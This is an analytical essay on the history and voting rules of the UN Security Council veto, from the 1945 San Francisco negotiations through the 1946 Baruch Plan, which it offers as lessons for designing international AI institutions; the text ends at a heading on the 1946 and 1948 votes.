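# Permanent seats and the veto in the UN Security Council, and the lesson for AI institutions

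## How the Security Council votes and who can block it

The United Nations Security Council is the UN's fifteen-member body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. It has five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Any of them can veto a substantive proposal by voting against it, even if the other fourteen members support it. The General Assembly, which includes all 193 UN member states, elects the other ten members for two-year terms. These elected members have no veto. The five permanent members gained their position in 1945, at the San Francisco conference that settled the UN's founding treaty, and they still hold it. Designers of international institutions for artificial intelligence now face a related choice, because the few states that host or control most of the computing power needed for advanced AI could ask for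 similar lasting privileges.

### What the Council can do that the Assembly cannot

The Assembly gives every state one vote, but on questions of peace it can only recommend. Under Articles 10 to 14 of the United Nations Charter, the founding treaty, it may discuss anything within the treaty's scope and make recommendations to states or to the Council. It must refer any question that requires action to the Council. While the Council is dealing with a dispute, the Assembly may not make recommendations on it unless the Council asks. The Assembly's strongest power is over money, since it approves the UN budget and divides the cost among the members.

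Security Council decisions bind all UN members, who "agree to accept and carry out" them under Article 25 of the Charter. Under Article 103, Charter obligations prevail over any other treaty, so a state cannot use a trade agreement to justify ignoring Council sanctions. The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII. It first determines, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting trade, transport and communications or breaking off diplomatic relations. If it considers those inadequate, it may act with air, sea or land forces under Article 42. Under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, the Council mostly makes recommendations, which are not binding.

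The Assembly also needs the Council's recommendation to appoint the Secretary-General and to admit, suspend or expel members. As Stojkovski explains in *The Veto in the UN Security Council*, the veto applies to these recommendations too. A permanent member can therefore veto a recommendation for its own expulsion.

Article 23 sets out who sits on the Council and treats permanent and elected members differently. It sets a loose test for the ten elected seats, under which the General Assembly must pay regard to a candidate's contribution to peace and security and to fair geographical distribution. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?*, updated in September 2026, lists the regional shares: three seats for Africa; two each for the Asia-Pacific, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Western Europe and others; and one for Eastern Europe. A candidate needs two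 thirds of the votes in the Assembly, and an elected member cannot serve two terms in a row. In 2026 the elected members are Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia.

Article 23 of the UN Charter lists the five permanent members by name and sets no test for holding a permanent seat, such as how much a member contributes. The list still includes the "Republic of China" and the "Union of Soviet Socialist Republics", although the People's Republic of China has held the Chinese seat since 1971 and Russia has held the Soviet seat since 1991.

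### Nine votes and no permanent member against

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, each member of the Council has one vote. On procedural matters, any nine affirmative votes are enough. On all other matters, which lawyers call substantive, the nine must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". This requirement gives each permanent member a veto, although the word "veto" does not appear in the Charter.

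One permanent member can stop a substantive proposal by voting no. Any seven members can also stop one by withholding their support, because a proposal needs nine yes votes and at most eight would remain. Seven of the ten elected members could therefore block something that all five permanent members want, but they would have to agree among themselves, and half of the elected members leave the Council every year.

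The phrase "concurring votes" seems to require yes votes from all five permanent members, and most delegates in 1945 read it that way. *Squaring the circle* (Hosli, Moody and colleagues, 2011) reports that the San Francisco conference understood an abstention to have much the same effect as a no, and that practice changed after a Soviet precedent. Today only an explicit no vote from a permanent member counts as a veto. The International Court of Justice (1971) accepted this practice in its advisory opinion on Namibia, after South Africa objected that two permanent members had abstained on the resolution requesting the opinion. Absence has the same effect as abstention. A permanent member can therefore let through a proposal it dislikes without endorsing it, and in law nine elected members could adopt a binding resolution while all five permanent members abstained.

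The border between procedural and substantive matters is less clear, because Article 27 defines neither. Stojkovski recounts that an Assembly committee sorted 98 kinds of decision into the two classes in 1948, and that the Council declined to adopt the result when the Assembly proposed it the following year. The Council instead built up its own list case by case. It treats matters such as putting an item on the agenda, adjourning a meeting, inviting a state to take part and calling an emergency special session of the Assembly as procedural. In 1945 the great powers had claimed that the veto also covered the question of which class a matter belonged to. That would allow a permanent member to cast a "double veto", first to classify a matter as substantive and then to defeat it. No double veto has occurred since 1959. Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting on decisions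 about its peaceful settlement, but the Council has never applied this rule consistently.

A veto can prolong measures as well as prevent them. If the Council imposes sanctions with no end date, lifting them takes a new resolution, which any permanent member can defeat. Stojkovski calls this the "reverse veto" and gives the example of Iraq in the 1990s, when the United States and the United Kingdom kept sanctions in place against the wishes of the rest of the Council. The Council's usual remedy is to give a measure an expiry date, so that continuing it requires a new vote. It does this more often for military measures than for economic sanctions.

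### The veto over changing the rule

Removing a state's veto or giving one to another state requires amending the Charter. Under Article 108, two thirds of the General Assembly's members, or 129 of 193 states, must vote for an amendment. The same number must then ratify it, "including all the permanent members of the Security Council".

Article 109 offers another route, a general conference to review the whole treaty. Two thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Council can convene one, so no permanent member can veto the meeting. But any changes the conference recommends take effect only when two thirds of UN members have ratified them, again including all five permanent members.

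Each permanent member has a veto over Council decisions and another over amendments to the Charter. The veto over amendments lets it stop all the other states from abolishing the veto over decisions, creating a new permanent seat, or removing its name from Article 23. The privilege is therefore entrenched, because it can be changed only by amendment and the states that benefit from it can block amendments. Without the veto over amendments, 129 states could abolish the veto over decisions.

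A resolution can pass if a permanent member abstains, but a Charter amendment cannot come into force until every permanent member ratifies it. Article 108 sets no deadline for ratification, so a permanent member can block an amendment indefinitely without ever announcing a refusal. Each state ratifies through its own constitutional procedures, so a national legislature can also hold up an amendment that its government supports.

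The UN Charter can be amended to change the Council, as in 1965, when an amendment enlarged it from eleven members to fifteen by adding elected seats. But Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council's work, expects the veto to remain in its current form for the foreseeable future, because all five holders would have to ratify any change to it (*Living with the Veto*, 2026).

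### Why states accept unequal control

Political scientists have a general explanation, developed for international institutions of every sort, for why some fifty governments would sign a treaty on these terms. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) starts from the premise that states design institutions deliberately, to advance their own goals. It compares institutions on five features: membership, scope, centralisation, flexibility and control. Control is how members take collective decisions, and the paper looks mainly at voting, including whether all members have equal votes and whether a minority can veto. Control asymmetry means that members have unequal power over an institution's decisions.

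Koremenos and colleagues conjecture that "asymmetry of control increases with asymmetry among contributors (number)." "Number" is one of their explanatory variables, and it covers both how many actors an issue involves and how unequal their capabilities are. They reason that some states demand more control because they pay more or because the institution cannot succeed without their cooperation, and the other states grant it to keep them in. One of their examples is the Council itself, whose permanent members received their position because other states considered their military and financial support essential for enforcing resolutions. Another is the International Monetary Fund, where the larger economies supply more of the capital and cast more of the votes.

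This is a plausible account of 1945, with two qualifications. First, Koremenos and colleagues call their propositions conjectures because they do not derive them formally, and a case that illustrates a conjecture cannot also test it independently. Second, unequal contributions do not explain why the privilege was a veto, since extra votes would also have rewarded the large contributors, as they do at the International Monetary Fund. Another conjecture in the same paper, that a state's individual power to block rises with uncertainty about the state of the world, fits the veto better. States dislike risk, and a veto protects its holder from decisions that nobody can foresee when the treaty is signed.

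The larger gap is that if control follows contributions, it should have shifted as the contributors changed, and on the Council it has not. Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge that institutions rarely adjust at once to the rise and decline of states, and that Japan and Germany play modest roles in the UN because they could not reverse the decision of 1944–45 to leave them out of the Council. The bargain over contributions can explain why control was unequal at the founding, but the amendment rule is needed to explain why the same five seats still carry the veto eighty years later.

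### How unequal the rule is

Game theorists have several ways to measure how unequally control is divided, and restating the Council's rule as a weighted vote helps. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (2023) gives each permanent member seven votes and each elected member one, and requires 39 of the 45 votes to pass a proposal. A proposal gets only 38 votes if one permanent member is missing and the other fourteen members support it, or if all five permanent members support it but only three elected ones do. The weights reproduce the real rule exactly, as long as every member votes yes or no.

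The best-known measure of voting power is the Shapley–Shubik index, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik introduced in 1954. If the fifteen members join in support of a proposal one at a time, the pivotal member is the one whose arrival turns a losing group into a winning one. A member's index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal.

An elected member is pivotal only if it arrives ninth, with all five permanent members and exactly three other elected members already there. There are 84 ways to choose those three from the other nine elected members. The eight earlier arrivals can come in 8! orders (8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1), and the six later ones in 6! orders. All fifteen members together have 15! possible orders. The index of one elected member is therefore

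84 × 8! × 6! ÷ 15! = 4/2145, or about 0.19%.

By this measure, the ten elected members together have 40/2145 of the power. The five permanent members share the remaining 2105/2145 equally, so each has 421/2145, or about 19.6%. A permanent member therefore has about 105 times the power of an elected one, and the five together hold just over 98% of the total.

Another way to measure how hard it is for the Council to act is to count the voting patterns that pass a proposal. If each of the fifteen members votes yes or no, there are 2 to the power of 15, or 32,768, possible patterns. A proposal passes only if all five permanent members and at least four elected members vote yes. The ten elected members have 1,024 possible patterns, of which 176 contain three yes votes or fewer. The other 848 pass a proposal when all five permanent members vote yes, and they make up 2.6% of the 32,768 patterns.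 This share is Coleman's index of a body's power to act, and Hosli and colleagues report the same value. If any nine votes were enough, 9,949 patterns would pass, or about 30%. Almost all of the difficulty comes from the permanent members. All five vote yes in only one of every 32 patterns, and in 83% of those, at least four elected members also vote yes.

How much more power permanent members have than elected ones depends heavily on the index used. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) compares the Shapley–Shubik index with two others. The Banzhaf index counts the winning combinations of votes in which a member could defeat the proposal by switching from yes to no. There are 848 for a permanent member and 84 for an elected one. The Deegan–Packel index counts only winning groups that would lose if any member left, and divides the credit equally within each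 group. On the Council, these groups always consist of the five permanent members and four elected ones.

| Index | Each permanent member | Each elected member | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | 19.6% | 0.19% | about 105 to 1 |
| Banzhaf | 16.7% | 1.65% | about 10 to 1 |
| Deegan–Packel | 11.1% | 4.4% | 2.5 to 1 |

Abe points out that critics of a voting rule have a reason to quote the index that makes power look concentrated, while its defenders have a reason to quote the one that makes power look dispersed. The ratio of 105 to 1 is therefore weak evidence on its own. An index is more useful for comparing two voting rules, provided the same index is used for both. The 2.6% figure does not depend on the choice of index.

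These figures describe the voting rule, not how states behave. Coleman's index treats each vote as an independent coin toss, which Hosli and colleagues defend as a way to assess a rule apart from the preferences of whoever votes under it. They also tested this assumption using the permanent members' votes in the Assembly between 1946 and 2002. The result hardly changed, partly because the United States, Britain and France tended to vote together and against Russia and China, so the correlations largely cancelled out. But no votes on the Council are rare, and a draft heading for defeat usually never reaches a vote, so 2.6% is not the share of drafts that the Council adopts. Permanent members also differ in how often they use the veto, even though they have the same index. By the Council on Foreign Relations' count, Russia had blocked 162 resolutions by August 2026, including those of the Soviet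 years, while France and the United Kingdom have not cast a veto since 1989.

Much of the veto's effect does not appear in voting records. A permanent member can privately threaten a veto to keep a proposal from reaching a vote or to weaken it beforehand. Diplomats call this a pocket veto. Hosli and colleagues describe a 2004 French draft on protecting children in armed conflict, which drew on a list of affected places that included Chechnya and Northern Ireland. Russia and the United Kingdom objected. In closed talks, the phrase "armed conflicts" became "situations of concern", and the Council adopted the resolution unanimously.

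## San Francisco, 1945: how five states obtained permanent seats and the veto

### Unanimity in the League of Nations

The veto of 1945 was narrower than the rule it replaced. The League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War founded in 1919, had a small Council and an Assembly of all its members. Decisions in both normally needed the agreement of every member present. James (2023), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, counts as many as 15 vetoes in the Council and, at the League's peak membership, 58 in the Assembly.

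The League of Nations' unanimity rule did not apply to procedural questions. Under Article 15 of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty, the votes of states that were parties to a dispute did not count either. But the great powers noted in a 1945 statement, reprinted in the United Nations' *Origin and Evolution*, that most disputes came up under Article 11, where those votes did count. After Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, it vetoed a resolution condemning the invasion and later left the League.

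The United States never joined the League, although President Woodrow Wilson had proposed it and the Covenant gave the country a permanent Council seat. Senators objected mainly to Article 10, which committed members to defend one another's territory and independence. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge argued that it would take from Congress the power to declare war. James's account shows that every Council member had a veto, so *Research note on the UN Charter*, by Van der Merwe and Hadshar, is wrong to attribute the American refusal to the lack of one. A veto gave no protection against the Article 10 duty, which came from the treaty itself rather than from a Council vote. The Covenant won a majority in the Senate but not the two thirds that a treaty needs.

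The planners of the 1940s concluded that the League of Nations had given too many states a veto, had no armed force, and had operated without the United States, the world's largest economy. The League had also expelled the Soviet Union for attacking Finland, and Joseph Stalin still resented this when he negotiated the rules of the UN.

### The American drafts and the deadlock at Dumbarton Oaks

The US State Department did most of the early drafting, under an official named Leo Pasvolsky. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China to keep the peace after the war as the "Four Policemen". In October 1943 the four governments declared in Moscow that they would found a general organisation based on the "sovereign equality" of states, a phrase that smaller countries later used to argue against the veto.

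On 29 December 1943 Secretary of State Cordell Hull sent Roosevelt a plan with three voting rules for the new Council. Procedural questions would need a simple majority and most other subjects two thirds. For disputes and the use of force, the plan left open whether to require a three-quarters vote or the unanimity of the four permanent members. Under either option, a party to the dispute would have to abstain. The State Department told the president that it had reached no firm conclusion, but it was still considering a Council in which no single state could block the use of force.

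The four powers negotiated the first joint draft of the Charter between August and October 1944 at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington. They met in two rounds because the Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan and did not want to negotiate with China, which was. They agreed on a Council of eleven members, with permanent seats for themselves and "in due course" for France, but could not agree on how the Council should vote.

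All four governments wanted a veto for the permanent members. They disagreed only about whether a permanent member should keep its vote when it was a party to the dispute, which the Soviet negotiators wanted and the American, British and Chinese negotiators opposed. Staff from the American, British and Soviet delegations worked out a compromise, but on 13 September the Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, rejected it. The published proposals said only that the voting procedure was still under consideration. In December Stalin repeated the refusal in a letter to Roosevelt.

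This is James's main correction to the popular story that Stalin forced a veto on reluctant democracies. Their reluctance concerned the obligation to abstain, and even that weakened once American politicians thought about how the obligation would apply to their own country. A memorandum of 8 January 1945 records Roosevelt's worry that the Council might take up a quarrel between the United States and Mexico in which the United States had no vote.

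### The Yalta formula

The compromise came from Roosevelt. Edward Stettinius, who had succeeded Hull as secretary of state, later told the American delegation that the president had devised it himself between August 1944 and January 1945. Roosevelt, Stalin and Winston Churchill agreed on it at Yalta, in the Crimea, in February. On the first evening Churchill was inclined to accept the Soviet position, but his foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, argued against it in front of the Americans. On 7 February the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said he was satisfied with the American text.

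The formula kept the duty to abstain for votes on the peaceful settlement of disputes and dropped it for votes on sanctions and force. Any decision needed seven votes out of eleven.

| Type of decision | Can a permanent member outside the dispute veto it? | Can a permanent member that is a party veto it? |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | No | No |
| Peaceful settlement of a dispute | Yes | No, it must abstain |
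| Sanctions or force | Yes | Yes |

Each side made concessions, but the Soviet Union kept the rule that mattered most to it, that the Council could not act against a permanent member without that member's consent. The Council could still recommend how a permanent member should settle a dispute.

The formula also had an odd result, which Australia's external affairs minister, Herbert Vere Evatt, pointed out at San Francisco. A great power that was a party to a dispute could not stop the Council from helping to settle it, but a great power with no part in the dispute could, even if the other ten members and both parties wanted help.

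### Why Washington and Moscow both required a veto

Roosevelt and his successor, Harry Truman, needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate, and both remembered that Wilson had failed to get them for the League of Nations. They included senior Republicans in the negotiations and made sure that the new organisation could not send American troops to war without American consent. Unlike the Covenant, the UN Charter contained no standing promise to defend every member's borders, so a duty to fight could come only from a Council decision, which the United States could veto. Truman wrote in his memoirs that "without such a veto no arrangement would have passed the Senate." Senator Tom Connally, a Democrat in the American delegation, argued that the United States should be able to say no because it would supply most of the resources and manpower.

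Senator Arthur Vandenberg, the leading Republican in the delegation, expressed mixed views of the veto. James quotes him as "thrilled" by how conservative it was "from a nationalist standpoint". Yet the State Department's *Minutes of the Fifty-Fifth Meeting (Executive Session) of the United States Delegation* (1945) record him saying on 26 May that he accepted the Yalta formula only because he was forced to, and asking why the veto had to cover investigations. These remarks make sense together if he wanted a veto over the use of American force but saw no need for one over investigations.

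The Soviet government had different reasons. In 1945 it could expect few supporters on the Council, and it had learned from its expulsion from the League what other states could do by voting together. The United States could usually count on enough votes to defeat a proposal it disliked, so it would have risked much less by abstaining in its own disputes, or even by accepting a supermajority rule with no veto.

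Writers have variously blamed the veto on the United States and the Soviet Union. The journalist Edward Epstein called it "mainly an American invention", but James finds too little evidence for that and prefers to speak of "multiple parentage". He cites James Reston of the *New York Times*, who observed in 1946 that the Soviet government and the American Senate both opposed weakening the veto, and that no group of nations could withstand such a coalition.

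### How China and France joined the other three

China and France were weaker than the other three in 1945, and each owed its seat largely to a sponsor. The United States pressed for China because it wanted a counterweight in Asia. Britain pressed for France. James says that the British wanted a counterweight to the Soviet Union on the European continent and a second colonial empire among the permanent members, while van der Merwe and Hadshar say that Churchill wanted another European power to balance American influence within the Western bloc. These motives are compatible, and none has much to do with how much France could then help enforce the peace. For a time, Roosevelt also wanted the others to consider Brazil, which would have made six permanent members.

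France's leaders resented their exclusion from Yalta, declined to join the four powers in sponsoring the San Francisco conference, and signalled that they would not take a permanent seat. France could instead have led the smaller states. Stettinius lobbied it to reconsider, and French officials began to see that a veto could help France keep its colonies. One diplomat cabled Paris that the veto could sometimes be an annoyance but could also keep the Council from "meddling unduly" in French affairs. France took the seat, and at San Francisco a committee accepted a Canadian suggestion to delete the words "in due course" from the provision for France's seat. The historian Stephen Schlesinger, whom James quotes, thinks that France's decision led to the gradual collapse of the campaign against the veto.

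### What the smaller states objected to

Fifty states attended the conference, which ran from 25 April to 26 June 1945. Each delegation had one vote, and substantive decisions needed two thirds of those voting. In theory, the smaller states had enough votes to reject the Yalta formula.

Most of the smaller states wanted to limit the veto, not abolish it. *Dispute over Veto*, a newspaper report from May 1945, noted that they were ready to let the great powers block the use of force or sanctions, even against a great power accused of aggression. They wanted to remove the veto from the earlier stage, when the Council would investigate a dispute and suggest ways to settle it. "What we object to is a veto on a talking match," said Evatt, who became their most active spokesman. He accepted a veto in a "shooting-match" because the great powers would do the fighting.

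*Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945) reported to Canberra on the debate in the responsible committee, which opened on 17 May. New Zealand asked the four sponsors to explain exactly which decisions the veto covered. Only Britain answered, and its delegate thought the veto did not apply to investigations. Evatt, reading the same text, thought it did. Fourteen other delegations, including Canada, Brazil, Mexico, Egypt and Greece, supported Australia's view that the veto should not apply to peaceful settlement. Besides the sponsors, only Czechoslovakia, Norway, Yugoslavia and the two Soviet republics with their own seats, Ukraine and Byelorussia, spoke against this view. South Africa and France said they would vote for the veto formula only to keep the great powers united.

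A subcommittee then tried to clear up the confusion. At the Soviet delegate's suggestion, its other members wrote out their questions for the sponsors. Australia drafted 15. The final list, delivered on 22 May, had 22 questions according to Forde and Evatt and 23 according to the UN's own history. Pasvolsky, who had to help answer them, told his colleagues that the questionnaire had come from "a badly considered remark" by the Russians.

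The questions exposed a split among the sponsors. On 1 June Molotov held that a permanent member could veto even the discussion of a dispute. The State Department had publicly said the opposite in March. Truman's envoy Harry Hopkins, who was in Moscow mainly to talk about Poland, raised the matter with Stalin on 6 June. Stalin behaved as if he had never heard of it, asked Molotov to explain, called it "an insignificant matter" and accepted the American position. Stettinius later wrote that there would have been no United Nations at San Francisco if Stalin had backed Molotov.

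The four sponsors replied the next day. They confirmed that no single member could prevent the Council from discussing a dispute or hearing the parties, but said the veto would apply to any step beyond that. They argued that an investigation could begin a "chain of events" that ended in enforcement, because once the Council had looked into a dispute and found it dangerous, it would have to take further steps or fail in its duty. Since the permanent members would carry the main burden of enforcement, the sponsors argued, they could not be expected to act on a decision they had opposed. The sponsors added that the great powers were asking for nothing new, because permanent members of the League's Council had always had a veto, and that five non-permanent members voting together could also block a decision.

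The comparison with the League was accurate, although small states on the League's Council had also held the same right. The chain-of-events argument was weaker, because a permanent member could still veto sanctions or force at the end of the chain. A vote to investigate could therefore embarrass it but not commit its army.

Several American delegates shared these doubts in private. At the meeting on 26 May, Nelson Rockefeller, who handled relations with Latin America, said it was impossible to justify the veto over peaceful settlement. Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, was willing to agree to the formula but not to say he believed in it. John Foster Dulles, an adviser, suggested that the sponsors explain the formula without defending it. Vandenberg thought the honest answer to the small states was that Roosevelt had given his word.

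### The votes in June

Australia put its amendment to the vote anyway. The amendment would have let any seven Council members decide matters of peaceful settlement. Two days earlier, Evatt had explained the plan to Ben Chifley, Australia's acting prime minister, in *Evatt to Chifley* (1945). He expected to lose, because "under great pressure most countries will yield and hope for improvement in the future", but he wanted the objection on record and did not intend to wreck the Charter. Evatt cabled minutes after the vote that the amendment had lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions and five delegations absent. Those in favour included New Zealand, the Netherlands, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Cuba. Belgium, Canada and India abstained, although all three had declared support for the general position.

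Evatt called the result "remarkable evidence of general approval" for Australia's view. That was generous, but the abstentions do suggest that the 20 votes against the amendment overstate support for the formula on its merits. They also show how few governments were willing to vote against the great powers. Even if all fifteen abstainers had voted for the amendment, it would have had 25 votes out of 45, a majority but not two thirds.

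In the vote on the formula itself, however, the two-thirds rule worked against the sponsors. By James's account, the committee approved the formula by 30 votes to 2, with Colombia and Cuba against and 15 abstentions. The smaller states could have defeated the veto in committee if the abstainers had voted no, because 30 votes out of 47 would have been two short of the required two-thirds.

By his own account, Connally stood before the delegates with a copy of the draft Charter and told them that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but that they could also say, "We tore up the charter!" He then ripped up the draft and threw the pieces on the table. In another exchange he remarked that the United States could simply ally with Britain and Russia. The smaller states could not make a similar threat, because an organisation without the great powers would have been useless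 to them, while the great powers could have cooperated without one.

They won more on other subjects. In a press statement he cabled home on 23 June (Evatt to Makin), Evatt reckoned that the conference had adopted or made unnecessary 26 of Australia's 38 original amendments. The Assembly's right to discuss anything within the scope of the Charter dates from these negotiations.

The great powers conceded very little on future changes to the Charter. Australia had proposed that an amendment should take effect if two thirds of the Assembly approved it twice, with a majority that needed to include only three of the permanent members (Department of External Affairs, 1945). Evatt warned that the sponsors' version would give them a veto "in perpetuity". Several delegations said they could accept the voting formula more easily if a later conference could revise it without the permanent members' unanimous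 consent.

The State Department's *Minutes of the Sixteenth Five-Power Informal Consultative Meeting on Proposed Amendments* (1945) record the five powers' discussion on 6 June of a conference to review the Charter. Gromyko agreed to lower the Assembly vote needed to call one from three quarters to two thirds, on condition that all five powers would still have to ratify any changes it recommended. An American adviser replied that the ratification requirement was not in question. Gromyko also opposed any mention of a conference in the tenth year, because it would make the Charter look temporary. Connally described the American proposals as an attempt at "a harmless compromise". The finished Charter put the question of a conference on the Assembly's agenda for 1955.

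The conference also adopted a declaration that a member need not remain in the UN if an amendment won the necessary majority but then failed for lack of ratification. If a permanent member blocked an amendment by refusing to ratify it, states that wanted the change could leave but could not override the refusal.

### Whether the result was inevitable

The jurist Richard Goldstone, whom James quotes as representing the usual view, writes that there is "no question" that the great powers would have stayed out of the UN without permanent seats and the veto. The Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2 in July 1945, but it never voted on a Charter without a veto. Truman's verdict comes from memoirs published ten years later, and Connally was bargaining when he tore up the draft. Pasvolsky's remarks to the American delegation are better evidence, because he was not speaking to the people he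 had to persuade. He said that, as a matter of practical politics, the only alternative to the Yalta formula was unanimity of the whole Council, as in the League, but Vandenberg replied that there were other possibilities.

Van der Merwe and Hadshar wrote their note for Forethought, a research organisation, to see what might be learned from the UN's founding about future agreements on advanced AI. They conclude that some veto was close to inevitable because Congress demanded one and the Soviet Union would have insisted on the same right. They present this as a tentative finding from 20 hours of work that no specialist has reviewed. Their mistake about the League does not undermine the finding, because the evidence for what the Senate wanted in 1945 is separate.

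James's title suggests a sharper disagreement than his evidence supports. He argues that the United States might have managed without a veto if the Council had been full of friendly states and had decided by supermajority, a rule that the December 1943 plan shows officials had considered. But the same rule would have left the Soviet Union at risk of being outvoted, and James concludes that the UN could not have existed without vetoes for at least the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. He does show that it was still open how many other states would get a veto, which states they would be, and which decisions the veto would cover.

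His case is strong on how many states got permanent seats and which ones. France had to be persuaded to take its seat, and the British and American arguments for France and China were about regional balance. A Council with four vetoes was a real possibility in early 1945, and van der Merwe and Hadshar also judge that France's place was highly contingent.

The scope of the veto is harder to judge. Stalin gave up the veto over discussion in a single conversation, which suggests that the Soviet position was less firm than it appeared in San Francisco. Eleven days earlier, the American delegation had considered a last appeal to Moscow on the wider formula, which would have exempted investigations and peaceful settlement from the veto. It decided against the appeal, partly because Molotov and Gromyko had warned that they would treat any change as a breach of faith. Stalin might have refused, but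 the delegation did not ask him. Van der Merwe and Hadshar add that the wording of 1945 settled only part of the matter, because the permanent members soon began to use the veto on questions much less serious than war and peace. They suspect that the Cold War made this likely regardless of the Charter's wording.

The five powers argued least about the veto over amendments. They disagreed about when a review conference might meet and how many votes were needed to call one, but at the meeting on 6 June none of them proposed letting an amendment pass without their unanimous consent. When the Charter came into force on 24 October 1945, that rule protected France's seat, which France had hesitated to accept, as firmly as those of the United States and the Soviet Union.

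## Atomic energy, 1946 to 1957: a plan without a veto and a board with seats by technical rank

The delegates at San Francisco signed the Charter six weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima, and few of them knew that the United States was building an atomic bomb. In June 1946 the American government, which had insisted on its own veto a year earlier, proposed a single exception, under which no permanent member could veto the punishment of a state that broke an atomic treaty.

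### An authority to run the dangerous plants

In January 1946 the General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to keep atomic energy peaceful. Its twelve members were the eleven states then on the Security Council and Canada, and it could only make recommendations. American policy began with a March 1946 report by two groups, one led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and the other by David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority. They proposed that an international body run the dangerous parts of the industry itself, because inspectors who only visited national plants would discover a weapons programme too late.

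The report left out penalties. Wu (1972) explains in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, that the technical consultants considered punishment a political matter. OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, gives another reason: they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman appointed to the Commission that month, kept most of the design and added punishment for violations. His speech of 14 June (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946) called for an International Atomic Development Authority that would manage every plant making fissionable material in dangerous quantities. The Authority would also control the world's uranium and thorium and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. National bodies could still run research reactors and do other safer work under licence. The Authority's exclusive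 control would make inspection easier, because anyone else found running a dangerous plant would be in violation.

Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its knowledge, but only after the system of control, including penalties, was working. Baruch listed five violations, ranging from illegal possession of a bomb to wilful interference with the Authority. For these, he said, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." He did not propose changing the veto on other matters. A later American memorandum, which Wu summarises, kept the Security Council responsible for responding to serious violations and proposed changing only how it would vote on them.

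### Why Baruch insisted on the clause

Baruch argued publicly that the veto would leave too little time to act. He estimated that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left too little time for debate. The consultants had also estimated about a year, but they thought that was enough warning for other states to go to war. The need for speed is a reason to set a deadline for the Council's decision, but not quite a reason to remove the veto, because a veto can block a decision however much time there is.

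Wu finds other motives. The Soviet Union had used its veto often in the Council's first months, and American officials expected any violation to come from it or one of its allies. Baruch had also hoped to negotiate general disarmament. Wu suggests that after Secretary of State James Byrnes refused, Baruch may have sought the tightest guarantee he could get on atomic energy, the one subject left to him. This second motive is a guess about Baruch's character, and the fear of Soviet violations explains the clause well enough without it.

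The clause would have bound the United States too, but at less risk, because most Council members were friendly to it. The US delegation argued that the clause left the unanimity rule intact, since states would accept the exception freely in a separate treaty. Gromyko, who now represented the Soviet Union on the Commission, called it a revision of the Charter. Both arguments had some merit. A permanent member can promise in a treaty not to veto a certain kind of decision, but if it broke the promise, its no vote would still count under Article 27 of the Charter. Only an amendment could change that, and the Soviet Union could have blocked one by refusing to ratify it.

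### Acheson and the other American critics

Before the speech, Baruch's team met the Acheson and Lilienthal groups, whose members all opposed penalties. Lilienthal admitted that their plan was only a warning device, but the groups argued that nobody could have absolute security. Baruch also consulted the military chiefs. Wu reports that General Dwight Eisenhower and Admiral Chester Nimitz doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable, while General Carl Spaatz supported them. After the speech, delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. James E. Doyle, a State Department official, advised Acheson that it was unwise even to take up enforcement at that stage (*Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle*, 1946).

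*Memorandum of Conversation*, written by Ross, an adviser to the American delegation, records a three-hour conversation with Acheson on 2 November 1946. Acheson said that no sanction is automatic, because the world has no marshal or sheriff to enforce the law. He said everyone in Washington had the Soviet Union in mind as the violator. If it broke the treaty, he argued, the other states would divide into two blocs of roughly equal strength and there would be war, which was already the position without a treaty. Enforcement depended on governments' willingness to act, which a voting rule could not create. Acheson therefore thought Baruch's emphasis on enforcement had left the United States with an insoluble problem.

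This argument is strong for a permanent member with a large army, but weaker for a small state that a permanent member protects. Other governments might be able to punish such a state without a world war, and the protector's veto could then be the main obstacle. Acheson set small states aside because they were not the danger that worried Americans in 1946.

He thought the treaty needed some system of enforcement but should not rely on it heavily. He went along with letting Baruch put the plan to a vote, although he doubted that Baruch had the ten votes he claimed and had heard that the British disagreed.

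### What the Soviet Union refused

Gromyko presented a rival proposal five days after Baruch's speech. It began with a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy any they had, and it left the system of control for later. Only the United States had atomic weapons at the time. In July, Gromyko told the Commission that it would be "wrong, and perhaps fatal" to abandon the unanimity of the permanent members on questions of peace and security.

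The Soviet position on inspection softened during the autumn. The historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, describes cables in which Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals because they omitted international control. On 9 November Stalin approved adding permanent inspection bodies within the framework of the Security Council. By late December Gromyko had accepted that these bodies could take decisions by majority "in appropriate cases". The Soviet Union would thus allow a majority to run inspections but insisted on a veto over punishment, a distinction much like the one it had drawn at Yalta.

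### The votes of 1946 and 1948

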